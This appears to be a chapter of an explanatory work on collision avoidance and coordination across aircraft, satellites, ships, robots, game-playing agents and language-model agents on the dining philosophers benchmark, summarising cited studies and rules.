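None of the three versions appears to be in routine service. ACAS Xr still had no final standard in March 2026, when EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) invited comments on a draft until 4 May. The U.S. House of Representatives has passed a bill, the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026*, that would require the FAA to have the standard finished by the end of the year. The bill followed the collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.

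The same bill, which is not yet law, would also lead to a requirement for airliners to carry ACAS Xa by the end of 2031, with possible extensions of up to two years. Its wording implies that the equipment has not yet been certified. Even on that schedule, drones will encounter airliners with TCAS II into the 2030s.

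## One side moves and the other holds: satellites and ships

When a junior collision avoidance system yields to a senior one, both aircraft may still manoeuvre. Satellite operators and ships' officers often use a simpler division, in which one side moves and the other keeps to its expected path. Both sides must know in advance which one will move, and the other must stay on that path.

Satellites need such an arrangement because, like aircraft, they can cancel each other's manoeuvres. In low orbit, a short thruster burn in the direction of travel raises a satellite most about 45 minutes later, on the far side of its orbit. An extra 10 centimetres per second raises it by about 350 metres there. If two satellites would otherwise pass 50 metres apart, the gap grows to about 400 metres when only the upper one makes this burn, but stays at 50 metres when both do.

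### The missed messages about Aeolus

ESA (2019) describes the first time the European Space Agency had to move one of its satellites to avoid a satellite in a large constellation. In late August 2019, American tracking data showed that ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might collide with Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first 60 internet satellites, at 11:02 UTC on 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and the Starlink team replied within a day that it had no plan to act at that point.

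The collision probability exceeded ESA's threshold for action, 1 in 10,000, on the evening of 29 August. By 1 September it was about 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent the commands to raise Aeolus by 350 metres. The thrusters fired the next morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter, and Aeolus passed safely.

SpaceX had not seen ESA's later messages, and blamed a bug in its paging system in a statement quoted by IFLScience. The company also said that on 28 August both sides had considered a manoeuvre unnecessary. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, took some comfort from SpaceX's refusal to move because "it was at least clear who had to react", according to International Business Times.

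That clarity was less secure than it sounds, because SpaceX had described its plans before the probability rose more than tenfold and had not promised to hold whatever happened. If its staff had seen the new probability but not ESA's plan, they might sensibly have raised Starlink 44 by 350 metres, which would have cancelled ESA's manoeuvre. The bug happened to be harmless because it left SpaceX's staff unaware of the danger, so they had no reason to move.

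SpaceX now tells other satellite operators that it staffs a phone line around the clock and that emails to an urgent address will page its collision avoidance team.

### NASA holds and Starlink moves

In 2021, NASA and SpaceX agreed in a *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* that Starlink satellites would move to avoid NASA's, while NASA's would keep to their planned trajectories unless SpaceX informed NASA that this would not work. The agreement's stated reason is that the parties might otherwise manoeuvre into one another.

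Starlink is the natural side to move because it reacts faster. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes its automation. About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's path for the next 48 hours and compares it with the predicted paths of nearby objects. If the risk is too high, the software changes the path and checks again until it finds a safe one. Other operators usually decide on the ground and may need days to plan a manoeuvre.

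A NASA satellite that "holds" can still manoeuvre, as long as it follows the trajectory NASA has published. NASA normally shares its plans at least 24 hours ahead, which gives the US military time to check them against other objects. For emergency changes, it tries to give eight hours' notice. SpaceX sends its predicted trajectories at least three times a day.

If a Starlink satellite can no longer manoeuvre, NASA may have to move instead, so SpaceX must report the failure as soon as practical. The agreement requires only "reasonable efforts" from each side and creates no new legal claims. Hejduk and colleagues, who include NASA and SpaceX staff, call the arrangement effective and workable, but note that it puts all the manoeuvres on one side and restricts the other.

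They also think it would fail between two automated fleets. A Starlink satellite typically makes a planned manoeuvre within about five hours of finalising it, but the military checks trajectories only every eight hours, so the other operator may learn of the manoeuvre after it has happened. Even if only one fleet is responsible for avoiding collisions, a satellite in the other fleet could make a routine position correction into the manoeuvring satellite's new path.

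NASA and SpaceX tested a remedy with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also manoeuvre automatically. Both operators sent their trajectories to a fast screening service built by SpaceX, through which either could accept responsibility for moving. In the test NASA describes, Starling accepted responsibility, then planned and flew the manoeuvre itself while Starlink kept to its course. This showed that the roles need not be permanent, although it was a planned experiment between two cooperative operators.

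### Operators without an agreement

Most operators have no such agreement with SpaceX, which usually moves its own satellites. SpaceX (2026) reported to its US licensing authority, the Federal Communications Commission, that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in six months, or one every 76 seconds. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times, but where no agreement divided responsibility, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times.

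| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | more than 25,000 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The earlier figures come from the NASA study *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, de Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, and *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. They do not measure how much more dangerous orbit has become, because the fleet has grown and, as de Selding notes, SpaceX also lowered the collision risk at which its satellites maneuver.

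That threshold is now 3 in 10 million, about 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000. The difference probably helps to break the symmetry, because Starlink normally moves well before the other operator sees a reason to, so the two rarely consider moving at the same time. This would stop working if another automated fleet adopted the same threshold.

It also depends on the other satellite following its expected path. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite were due to pass about 9,000 metres apart. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite made an unannounced manoeuvre that cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX detected the change with the star cameras on its fleet, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour.

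Such manoeuvres are common. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that in six months SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared trajectories. These figures come from SpaceX, which has an interest in showing that others cause the problem, and no other operator publishes enough data to check them.

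Newly launched satellites are another gap in coordination. On 12 December 2025, one of nine satellites from a Chinese launch passed about 200 metres from Starlink-6079, according to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*. A SpaceX vice president complained that, as far as the company knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of existing satellites. The launch company, CAS Space, pointed out that the encounter came two days after launch, beyond the period that launch safety checks usually cover. Jonathan's Space Report adds that American tracking data arrived too late for Starlink to dodge. Neither side was therefore in a position to move.

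Operators can also disagree afterwards about whether anyone tried to coordinate. China complained to the United Nations about two Starlink encounters with its space station in 2021. According to The Space Review, the United States replied that it knew of no attempt by China to contact SpaceX or any American authority about them beforehand.

### Rules that are still voluntary

Hejduk and colleagues found in 2023 that operators did not have to register contact details with a screening authority, and that there was no standard for computers to exchange decisions about which satellite would move. ISO's *Space systems — Space Traffic Coordination* (2025) was still a committee draft in January 2025. The American government's new traffic service has shortened the wait for information. Test users can now have trajectories checked in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's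 *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*.

Private services are trying out right-of-way rules. Satcat's *Rules of the Road* assigns responsibility according to how well each satellite can manoeuvre, so one that cannot move holds. Operators can declare whether they will move. Satcat's *Operator Coordination* explains that if they declare nothing, the service assumes that a satellite with automatic collision avoidance will move. If both satellites have it, the service assumes that both will move, so the operators need another rule or a declaration to decide which one does.

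Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that the probability of a collision should not by itself authorise a satellite to move. When two automatic satellites use the same threshold, a probability above it means that one of them should move, but it doesn't determine which one.

SpaceX uses a different arrangement, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction", with satellites passing through its orbits on the way to their own. The other operator is responsible for moving while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX becomes responsible closer to the time. SpaceX can then still act if the first operator fails to move, without both being responsible at once. The handover has to be clear because a late burn by the first satellite could coincide with Starlink's response.

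### How ships divide the duty

The international rules for ships also let the second vessel act, but they set no fixed handover time. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* reproduces them.

The head-on case is simple because the same action works for both vessels. Under Rule 14, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard and pass on each other's port side, just as two drivers both keep right. An officer who is unsure whether the meeting is head-on must assume that it is.

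When two such vessels cross, one gives way and the other holds. Suppose ship A is heading north and ship B west, each at 12 knots and three nautical miles from the point where their courses cross. They will collide in 15 minutes. A has B on its starboard side, so Rule 15 requires A to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, to avoid crossing ahead of B. Rule 16 requires A to act early and substantially. If A turns 45 degrees to starboard after three minutes, it passes behind B, and the ships come no closer than 1.3 nautical miles.

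Rule 17 requires B to keep its course and speed, which lets A predict the result of its own turn. But suppose A does nothing. With five minutes left, the ships are 1.4 nautical miles apart, and B's officer decides that A won't act. Rule 17 now permits B to avoid the collision by its own manoeuvre. If the ships come so close that A's action alone can no longer prevent a collision, B must act.

Without this permission, B would have to hold its course while watching a collision develop. But A must still give way, so if A's officer notices the danger just as B's officer decides to stop waiting, both ships manoeuvre at once. The table gives their closest distance in nautical miles, assuming that each ship changes course or speed instantly five minutes before the collision would happen, then holds its new course and speed. Each turn is 90 degrees, and a ship that slows halves its speed.

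| | B holds | B slows | B turns to starboard | B turns to port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0 | 0.45 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **A slows** | 0.45 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| **A turns to starboard** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |

If B holds, A can avoid a collision by slowing or turning to starboard. If A holds, B can avoid one by slowing or turning to port. But the ships can still collide if both act. If both slow, they reach the crossing point together five minutes later than before. If A turns to starboard and B to port, A heads east and B heads south, and they collide at a right angle five minutes later.

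Rule 17 addresses the second combination by requiring a power-driven vessel in B's position, if circumstances allow, not to turn to port for a ship on its own port side. It does not rule out both ships slowing. B's best choice in the table is a turn to starboard, which works whatever A does. But shallow water or other traffic may prevent that turn, and a real ship needs time and room to make it.

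Officers do not always choose this way. The Nautical Institute's *Why do ships ‘zig’ when they should have ‘zagged’?* describes a simulator exercise in which pairs of officers commanded a vessel that should have held its course. Some departed from the rules, and one participant said, "It's easier to slide to port to give everyone room." In the crossing above, turning to port causes a collision if the other ship gives way properly. The Institute acknowledges that putting two officers in command at once was unrealistic.

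Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, explains that the holding vessel may depart from its duty to hold only when necessary, and that vessels which break the rules are responsible for the costs. An officer who acts too early therefore risks liability as well as a clash with the other ship's manoeuvre, but an officer who waits too long may not have room left to act. The rules do not specify a distance or time at which the permission to manoeuvre begins. Rowell (2020), in *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, used ship-tracking records to work out when and how the holding vessel should manoeuvre. Most collisions follow a breach of the rules, but Rowell thinks the rules themselves may be partly at fault.

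### When the ships disagree about the rule

Cannell (1981), in *Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination*, proposed to judge collision-avoidance rules more formally, by formalising what a successful rule must achieve and the practical difficulties it faces. Some writers on the subject had argued from personal experience and others from very general mathematics, with no accepted criteria for comparing the two. Cannell also thought the existing rules had several logical inconsistencies.

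Cannell cites Schelling and Lewis, whose ideas of focal points and conventions fit the crossing rule well. Ships could equally have given way to traffic on their port side, as long as they all did so. Cannell also cites P. G. Bennett's work on hypergames, in which the players may have different ideas of the game they are playing, a failure that a convention alone cannot prevent.

A ship that approaches another from the starboard side and slightly behind may be overtaking or crossing, depending on the angle. If it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), it is overtaking and must keep clear. If it approaches from further forward, the ships are crossing, and the ship ahead must give way because it has the other to starboard. Near the boundary, the ship behind may judge that they are crossing while the ship ahead judges that it is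 being overtaken, so both hold. If each makes the opposite judgement, both give way.

Under Rule 13, a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. This tells an unsure officer which role to take, but it doesn't correct an officer who is confident and wrong.

### Ships without crews

The right-of-way rules give special treatment to fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ships that cannot manoeuvre normally, but they have no category for crewless ships. An autonomous cargo ship therefore has the same duties as any other power-driven vessel, and its software has to turn phrases such as "as soon as it becomes apparent" into numbers.

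Two designers may choose incompatible distances at which their ships act. In the crossing above, B's software might be set to manoeuvre at 1.5 nautical miles if A has not given way, while A's software might be set to turn only at 1.4. B would then start its manoeuvre 21 seconds before A.

Researchers have proposed two main remedies and studied them largely in simulated encounters. A central planner can choose courses for all the ships, or the ships can exchange their intentions and negotiate. Both are harder in mixed traffic, where human officers often coordinate by radio and may interpret a situation differently from a program. Two autonomous ships could agree on a fixed handover time, as SpaceX and other satellite operators do, but a crewed ship would have to know that time too.

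## Robots and game-playing agents that cannot send messages

Two robots that meet in a warehouse aisle may have no right-of-way rules and no radios. Each can measure only the other's position and velocity, but if both run the same program, each can predict what the other will do. Roboticists use this idea to prevent collisions, and researchers who train agents for cooperative games have developed their own version. In both fields, the main difficulty is coordinating with an agent that runs a different program.

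### Why two careful robots swerve back and forth

A velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities that would eventually make a robot hit another object if that object kept its present velocity. The robot stays safe by choosing a velocity outside this set, usually the one that leads most directly to its goal.

Suppose two round robots, each a metre across, are 10 metres apart and heading straight at each other at 1 metre per second. Their centres would meet in five seconds. To pass without touching, the centres must be a metre apart by then, so the robots need a combined sideways speed of about 0.2 metres per second. If robot A keeps its forward speed, its velocity obstacle contains every sideways speed below 0.2, to the left or to the right.

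This works if B is a rolling barrel, but if B is a robot making the same calculation, the two robots oscillate. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) traces the oscillation step by step. In the first planning cycle, each robot assumes that the other will go straight, so each moves to its own left at 0.2 metres per second, giving a combined sideways speed of 0.4, twice what they need. In the second cycle, each robot measures the other moving aside at 0.2, which is enough by itself. Going straight is safe again and leads to the goal, so both do, which puts them back on a collision course, and in the third cycle they swerve again.

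In this example the robots would still narrowly miss each other, because each robot's swerves average 0.1 metres per second. But the paths are jagged, and real robots cannot change velocity instantly. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* that a robot can still collide while it is turning or speeding up to reach a safe velocity.

### Taking half the correction each

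Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha address this by having each robot choose the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the velocity obstacle. In the example, each robot then moves aside at 0.1 metres per second, which together gives the 0.2 they need.

| Planning cycle | Each robot's sideways speed, full correction | Each robot's sideways speed, half correction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 (collision course) | 0 (collision course) |
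| 1 | 0.2 (twice what is needed) | 0.1 (just enough) |
| 2 | 0 (collision course) | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The robots do not swing back in the second cycle because the averaging rule in effect has each robot assume that the other will make an equal and opposite change. If A went straight again, it would give up 0.1 of sideways speed. Under the rule, A assumes B would do the same, which would put them back on a collision course, so A keeps its new velocity.

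Van den Berg and colleagues proved that two robots following this rule neither collide nor oscillate if they pass each other on the same side. They also proved that the robots will pick the same side if each takes the permitted velocity closest to its current one. The robots can split the correction unequally, with one taking 30 percent and the other 70, as long as both use the same split.

In one simulation, 12 robots stood in a circle and each headed for the opposite point. Their paths through the middle were chaotic when they used ordinary velocity obstacles. The reciprocal rule produced smooth paths and no collisions. In a dense enough crowd, however, every available velocity may be forbidden. The program then picks the least bad one by weighing the time left before a collision against the detour, and the proof no longer applies.

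A 2011 successor, Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), starts from the smallest change in two robots' relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. Each robot must make at least half of that change, in the opposite direction to the other. This rules out all the robot's possible velocities on one side of a straight line. Each neighbour adds another line, and the robot looks for the best velocity that satisfies them all, which a computer can do very quickly. *Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) notes that ORCA assumes all agents follow the same policy, and that it may not allow for sensor errors or physical limits on how a robot can move.

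### When the other robot does something else

If the other object doesn't react, half the correction is too little. In the example, A would first move aside at 0.1 metres per second, find that B had not reacted, and add half of the remaining correction. Its sideways speed would rise to about 0.15, then 0.175, and so on towards 0.2. With the quarter-second cycles of the 2008 simulations, A has about 20 cycles before it meets B, which is plenty. With two cycles left, it would cover only about three quarters of the sideways distance it needs, and with one left, only half.

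Van den Berg and colleagues therefore have robots make the full correction when avoiding objects that do not react, such as a car driving past a group of pedestrians in one of their simulations. A robot must then know whether an object will react. Gao and colleagues describe two later methods that relax the fixed half share. VR-ORCA adjusts the shares to the positions of nearby robots, and AVOCADO estimates how much the other agent is cooperating from its behaviour. This estimate takes time to form, so it helps least in sudden encounters.

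Disagreeing about which side to pass on is worse than disagreeing about how much of the avoidance each robot should do. If A moves to its left and B moves to its right, both drift towards the same wall at the same speed and stay on a collision course, as two aircraft do if both climb. *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, by Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, reports that this happens even when both robots follow the reciprocal rule. The proof that robots choose compatible sides requires each to stay close to its current velocity, but in practice robots choose the velocity that best leads to their goals. A third robot nearby can also push one of them to the other side. The two robots then shuffle from side to side like people trying to pass each other in a corridor.

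The fix discourages robots from passing on the wrong side by requiring a larger correction there. Each robot calculates which side its current velocity favours. It needs to make only half the correction required to pass on that side, but all of the correction required to pass on the other. In the example, passing on the wrong side would take a correction of 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.1. A robot that is forced to the wrong side therefore no longer relies on the other robot to make part of the correction.

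Snape and colleagues tested this on small wheeled robots based on a vacuum cleaner and reported no collisions, even when they added sensor noise and delays. However, a single overhead camera located all the robots. Robots with separate sensors could disagree about which side to pass on. Noisy sensors caused similar disagreements in Asmar's aircraft simulations and made implicit coordination fail. When two robots meet exactly head-on, as in the example, neither side is closer, so a convention such as "keep right" would have to break the tie.

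### Self-play and cross-play

The reciprocal rule is simple enough that engineers can write it down and prove things about it. For more complicated tasks, researchers usually let agents learn by trial and error. The standard method is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

In self-play, copies of an agent learn a cooperative game together, so they can settle on any convention that works, however arbitrary. A second training run may settle on a different convention, and agents from the two runs may then fail to coordinate, as with the two aircraft manufacturers with opposite rules. Researchers test for this with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate runs. If the agents score much lower in cross-play than in self-play, they rely on private conventions.

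*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to illustrate the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine 1-point levers and scores 1 with its copy. Which lever it learns is a matter of chance, so on average two separately trained agents match in only one of nine pairings and score 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9-point lever. Self-play never finds this solution, because that lever is always the worse choice within a single training run.

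Other-Play finds it by changing the training. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling its situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Here, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. During training, the program relabels the game at random for each partner, so the two agents cannot agree on "the third lever from the left". If J is the average score of a pair of strategies, the two methods differ as follows:

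Self-play maximises J(first agent, second agent)

Other-Play maximises the average of J(first agent, relabelled second agent) over all relabellings

Under the second formula, any 1-point lever is worth 1/9 and the odd lever is worth 0.9. The odd lever would still be the better choice if its reward were only 0.12. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better than to use it too, as long as the levers have no labels that both sides can recognise.

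Other-Play resembles Schelling's focal points, since the agents converge on the option that stands out. But that option stands out because of the structure of the game rather than outside knowledge, such as what Schelling's players knew about New York. Other-Play steers agents away from choices that would require breaking symmetry, in the sense used for aircraft, and doesn't break it itself. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, it could do no better than random choice, which would average 0.1 points.

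### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Players share a limited supply of hints, each identifying all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Good players give these hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card", so the game depends heavily on convention.

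Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. They used permutations of the colours as the symmetries, because the colours are interchangeable under the rules. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its own cards was playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
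| Self-play with the prediction exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the prediction exercise | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The differences in the other column do not show up in the self-play column. In one failed pairing of plain self-play agents, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Combining the prediction exercise with Other-Play worked best. The prediction exercise alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it pushed agents to act on what they actually knew about their cards.

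Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the listed symmetries. An agent can no longer give blue a meaning that red lacks, but it can still use every colour hint as a code for "play your fifth card", and one of the trained agents did so. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance, which is easy for coloured cards but much harder for street traffic.

The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The test was small, but both agents played the same decks, and Other-Play scored higher on 15 of the 20, tied on two and scored lower on three.

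Tests with human players are slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore trained bots to stand in for them, using more than 147,000 games that people had played online. In two-player games with these bots, a self-play agent averaged 10.16 points and an Other-Play agent 13.91. The Other-Play agent often did well, with a median score of 19, but a good number of disastrous games lowered its average. A team that made three mistakes scored zero, whereas Hu's club members kept their points. A later method called Off-Belief Learning reached 21.04 without using any human games. Its agents interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference strategy had chosen them, which makes it hard for them to develop secret codes.

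### Playing with people

Recent work has mostly tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners by training them under varied conditions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and have to avoid getting in each other's way. They first trained a group of agents by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens, then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires anticipating its partner's moves.

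In games with 73 people, this agent scored higher than five earlier ones, and the players rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in either of the two kitchens used for the test. In a separate task, two agents had to meet at either of two goals, like the friends choosing a restaurant. An agent trained by self-play in varied surroundings still formed private conventions, and it scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the locations were unfamiliar.

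People and robots also lose sight of each other. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an agent to estimate where an unseen partner was and what they were likely to do next. The agent was tested with 12 simulated partners it had not trained with, and it had the highest average score of seven methods in all four layouts. In one layout it scored 125.8, compared with 77.3 for the best earlier method. Yang and colleagues report that a test with human players also supported their approach.

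*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the final score only weakly predicted how much people liked playing Hanabi with an agent. The agents' self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors.

### A shared method is not a shared convention

Cross-play usually pairs agents that came from the same code, so it can overstate how well agents from separate designers would coordinate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by building 22 versions of Other-Play, with different network designs and settings, for Yokai, another cooperative card game. They discarded the 11 that played badly even with themselves. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.85 points with agents from other versions and 4.89 with agents from their own, a difference well within the margin of error. One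 team wrote all the versions, but the result suggests that designers who agree on Other-Play need not agree on every detail of the software.

The agents have to agree on a method, or at least on compatible conventions. The clearest evidence comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), which tested Hanabi agents with four kinds of partner, including bots trained on human games and a hand-written bot that follows human players' published conventions.

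| Agent | Itself | Separate runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot with published conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

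The method in the first row almost closes the gap between self-play and cross-play without a list of symmetries. During training, it rewards agents for keeping their choices varied, which discourages arbitrary habits. The agents are close to perfect at cross-play within one method, which had been the field's main measure of progress, but they play very poorly with a competent partner who learned by a different method.

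The next two agents are programs written by Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.1, which had two hours to write and test each one but did not play in the games. When the model received the published conventions as ordinary text, its program scored almost as well with the convention-following bot as that bot does with itself (21.05). The hybrid is a neural network that learned by self-play while being nudged towards the moves of a program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

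Even without the text, Claude's program did far better with that bot than Off-Belief Learning did. The model had probably read about the conventions during its training, since the four models tested could recall most of them when asked. Other-Play assumes that the two sides share no such background, but language models have a great deal of it. Shared background may also help models from different companies coordinate, as they did in Yokai and in a newer version of Overcooked. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens in that game and its programs still beat every earlier method in them.

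Some of the programs also settled on a convention during play, by signalling a choice, noticing when the partner did something else, and changing their own action. A few failed attempts in a kitchen lose only a few soups, but aircraft need a convention before they meet because a failed attempt could cause a collision.

Agents that share an algorithm would still need someone to choose a rule for them. Suppose two manufacturers both used Other-Play for aircraft that meet at the same height and cannot exchange messages but can read each other's transponder addresses. The addresses would tell the aircraft apart, but "the lower address climbs" and "the lower address descends" would be equally good rules, like two of the 1-point levers in the lever game. Someone would have to pick one and tell both manufacturers.

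## Language-model agents that must act at the same moment

Without a rule, language models have to find complementary actions themselves. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this ability in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965 to study how programs that share resources can block one another.

### Five philosophers and five forks

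Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat but can pick up only one at a time. If all five pick up the fork on their right, each waits forever for the neighbour on the left to put a fork down. This is a deadlock, a circle of agents in which each waits for something the next one holds.

In the dining philosophers problem, an agent can safely take its right fork first as long as another agent takes its left fork first. The danger comes from every agent making the same choice, as when two aircraft both climb to avoid each other.

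One classical way to prevent deadlock is to have every agent take resources in a fixed order. In the dining philosophers problem, if the forks are numbered from 1 to 5 and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered of their two forks first, somebody can always proceed. The philosopher holding the highest-numbered fork in use either has both forks and can eat, or needs a fork with a higher number, which nobody holds.

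The other solution is for one philosopher to pick up the forks in the opposite order. If four start with the right fork and one with the left, two neighbours reach for the same fork first. One of them must wait without a fork, so the five cannot all hold one fork while waiting for another. The numbering rule has the same effect at a round table, because only the philosopher between forks 5 and 1 starts on the opposite side from the others.

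### Acting in turn and acting at once

In DPBench, each philosopher is a separate copy of a language model. At every step it can grab the left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It can see its own two forks but not the rest of the table. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it. The standard prompt asks the models to avoid deadlock but does not tell them how.

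Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran each test 20 or 30 times. The table gives the share of runs that ended in deadlock with five philosophers and no messages, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Agent | Acting at once | Acting in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) |
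| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |
| Random choices | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) |

When the agents had to act at the same time, every model deadlocked more often than agents that chose at random, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Reasoning can make coordination worse. In one transcript, three copies of GPT-5.2 each chose to follow a "consistent order" and take the right fork first, which immediately caused a deadlock. They seem to have misapplied the classical solution, ordering their hands instead of the forks.

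Taking turns helped most of the models because each could see which forks its neighbours had already taken, but part of the improvement may come from slower play. The random agents ate only 0.048 meals per step when they took turns, compared with 0.303 when they acted simultaneously, which suggests that the turn-taking runs contained fewer moves.

When the agents took turns, Claude failed for a different reason. It spent about 36 percent of its moves waiting, and in the failed runs no agent obtained two forks or released one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these runs as deadlocks, although the agents had not formed the classical circular wait.

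### Discussion, instructions and group size

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini, the model that had failed most often, changing one condition at a time while keeping all the philosophers acting at once.

| Change | Deadlock rate | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One message with each move | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of discussion before acting | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.557 |
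| Five rounds of discussion before acting | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Prompt with an odd-even rule | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Prompt that omits the goal | 100.0% (83.9–100.0) | 0.000 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

A single message did not help because it arrived one step late, after its sender had already moved. Adding such messages raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25 to 65 percent. Several rounds of discussion before acting gave the agents time to settle on different moves. Letting them remember the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

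The agents often did not do what they had announced. GPT-5.2's moves matched its single messages only 29 percent of the time. After three rounds of discussion, Gemini's matched 76.2 percent of the time, though the two figures come from different models. Gemini still avoided deadlock because only one philosopher at the table needs to break the circle. With two aircraft, a single move that differs from the announced one can send both the same way.

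Under the odd-even rule, a variation on the classical solutions, even-numbered philosophers were told to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. The models followed the rule reliably. It prevents deadlock, but when traced by hand over 30 steps, one philosopher gets ten meals, two get six each and two get none, because the lower-numbered philosopher wins every contested fork. These totals match the published meal rate and fairness score exactly.

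The models' deadlock rate fell at the larger table mostly because a larger group is less likely to all choose the same side by chance. If each philosopher tossed a coin to choose the first fork, the chance of this would be 1 in 4 with three philosophers, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. The random agents' deadlock rate also fell with ten philosophers, from 13.3 percent to zero. The models' lower rate therefore does not show that they coordinate better in larger groups.

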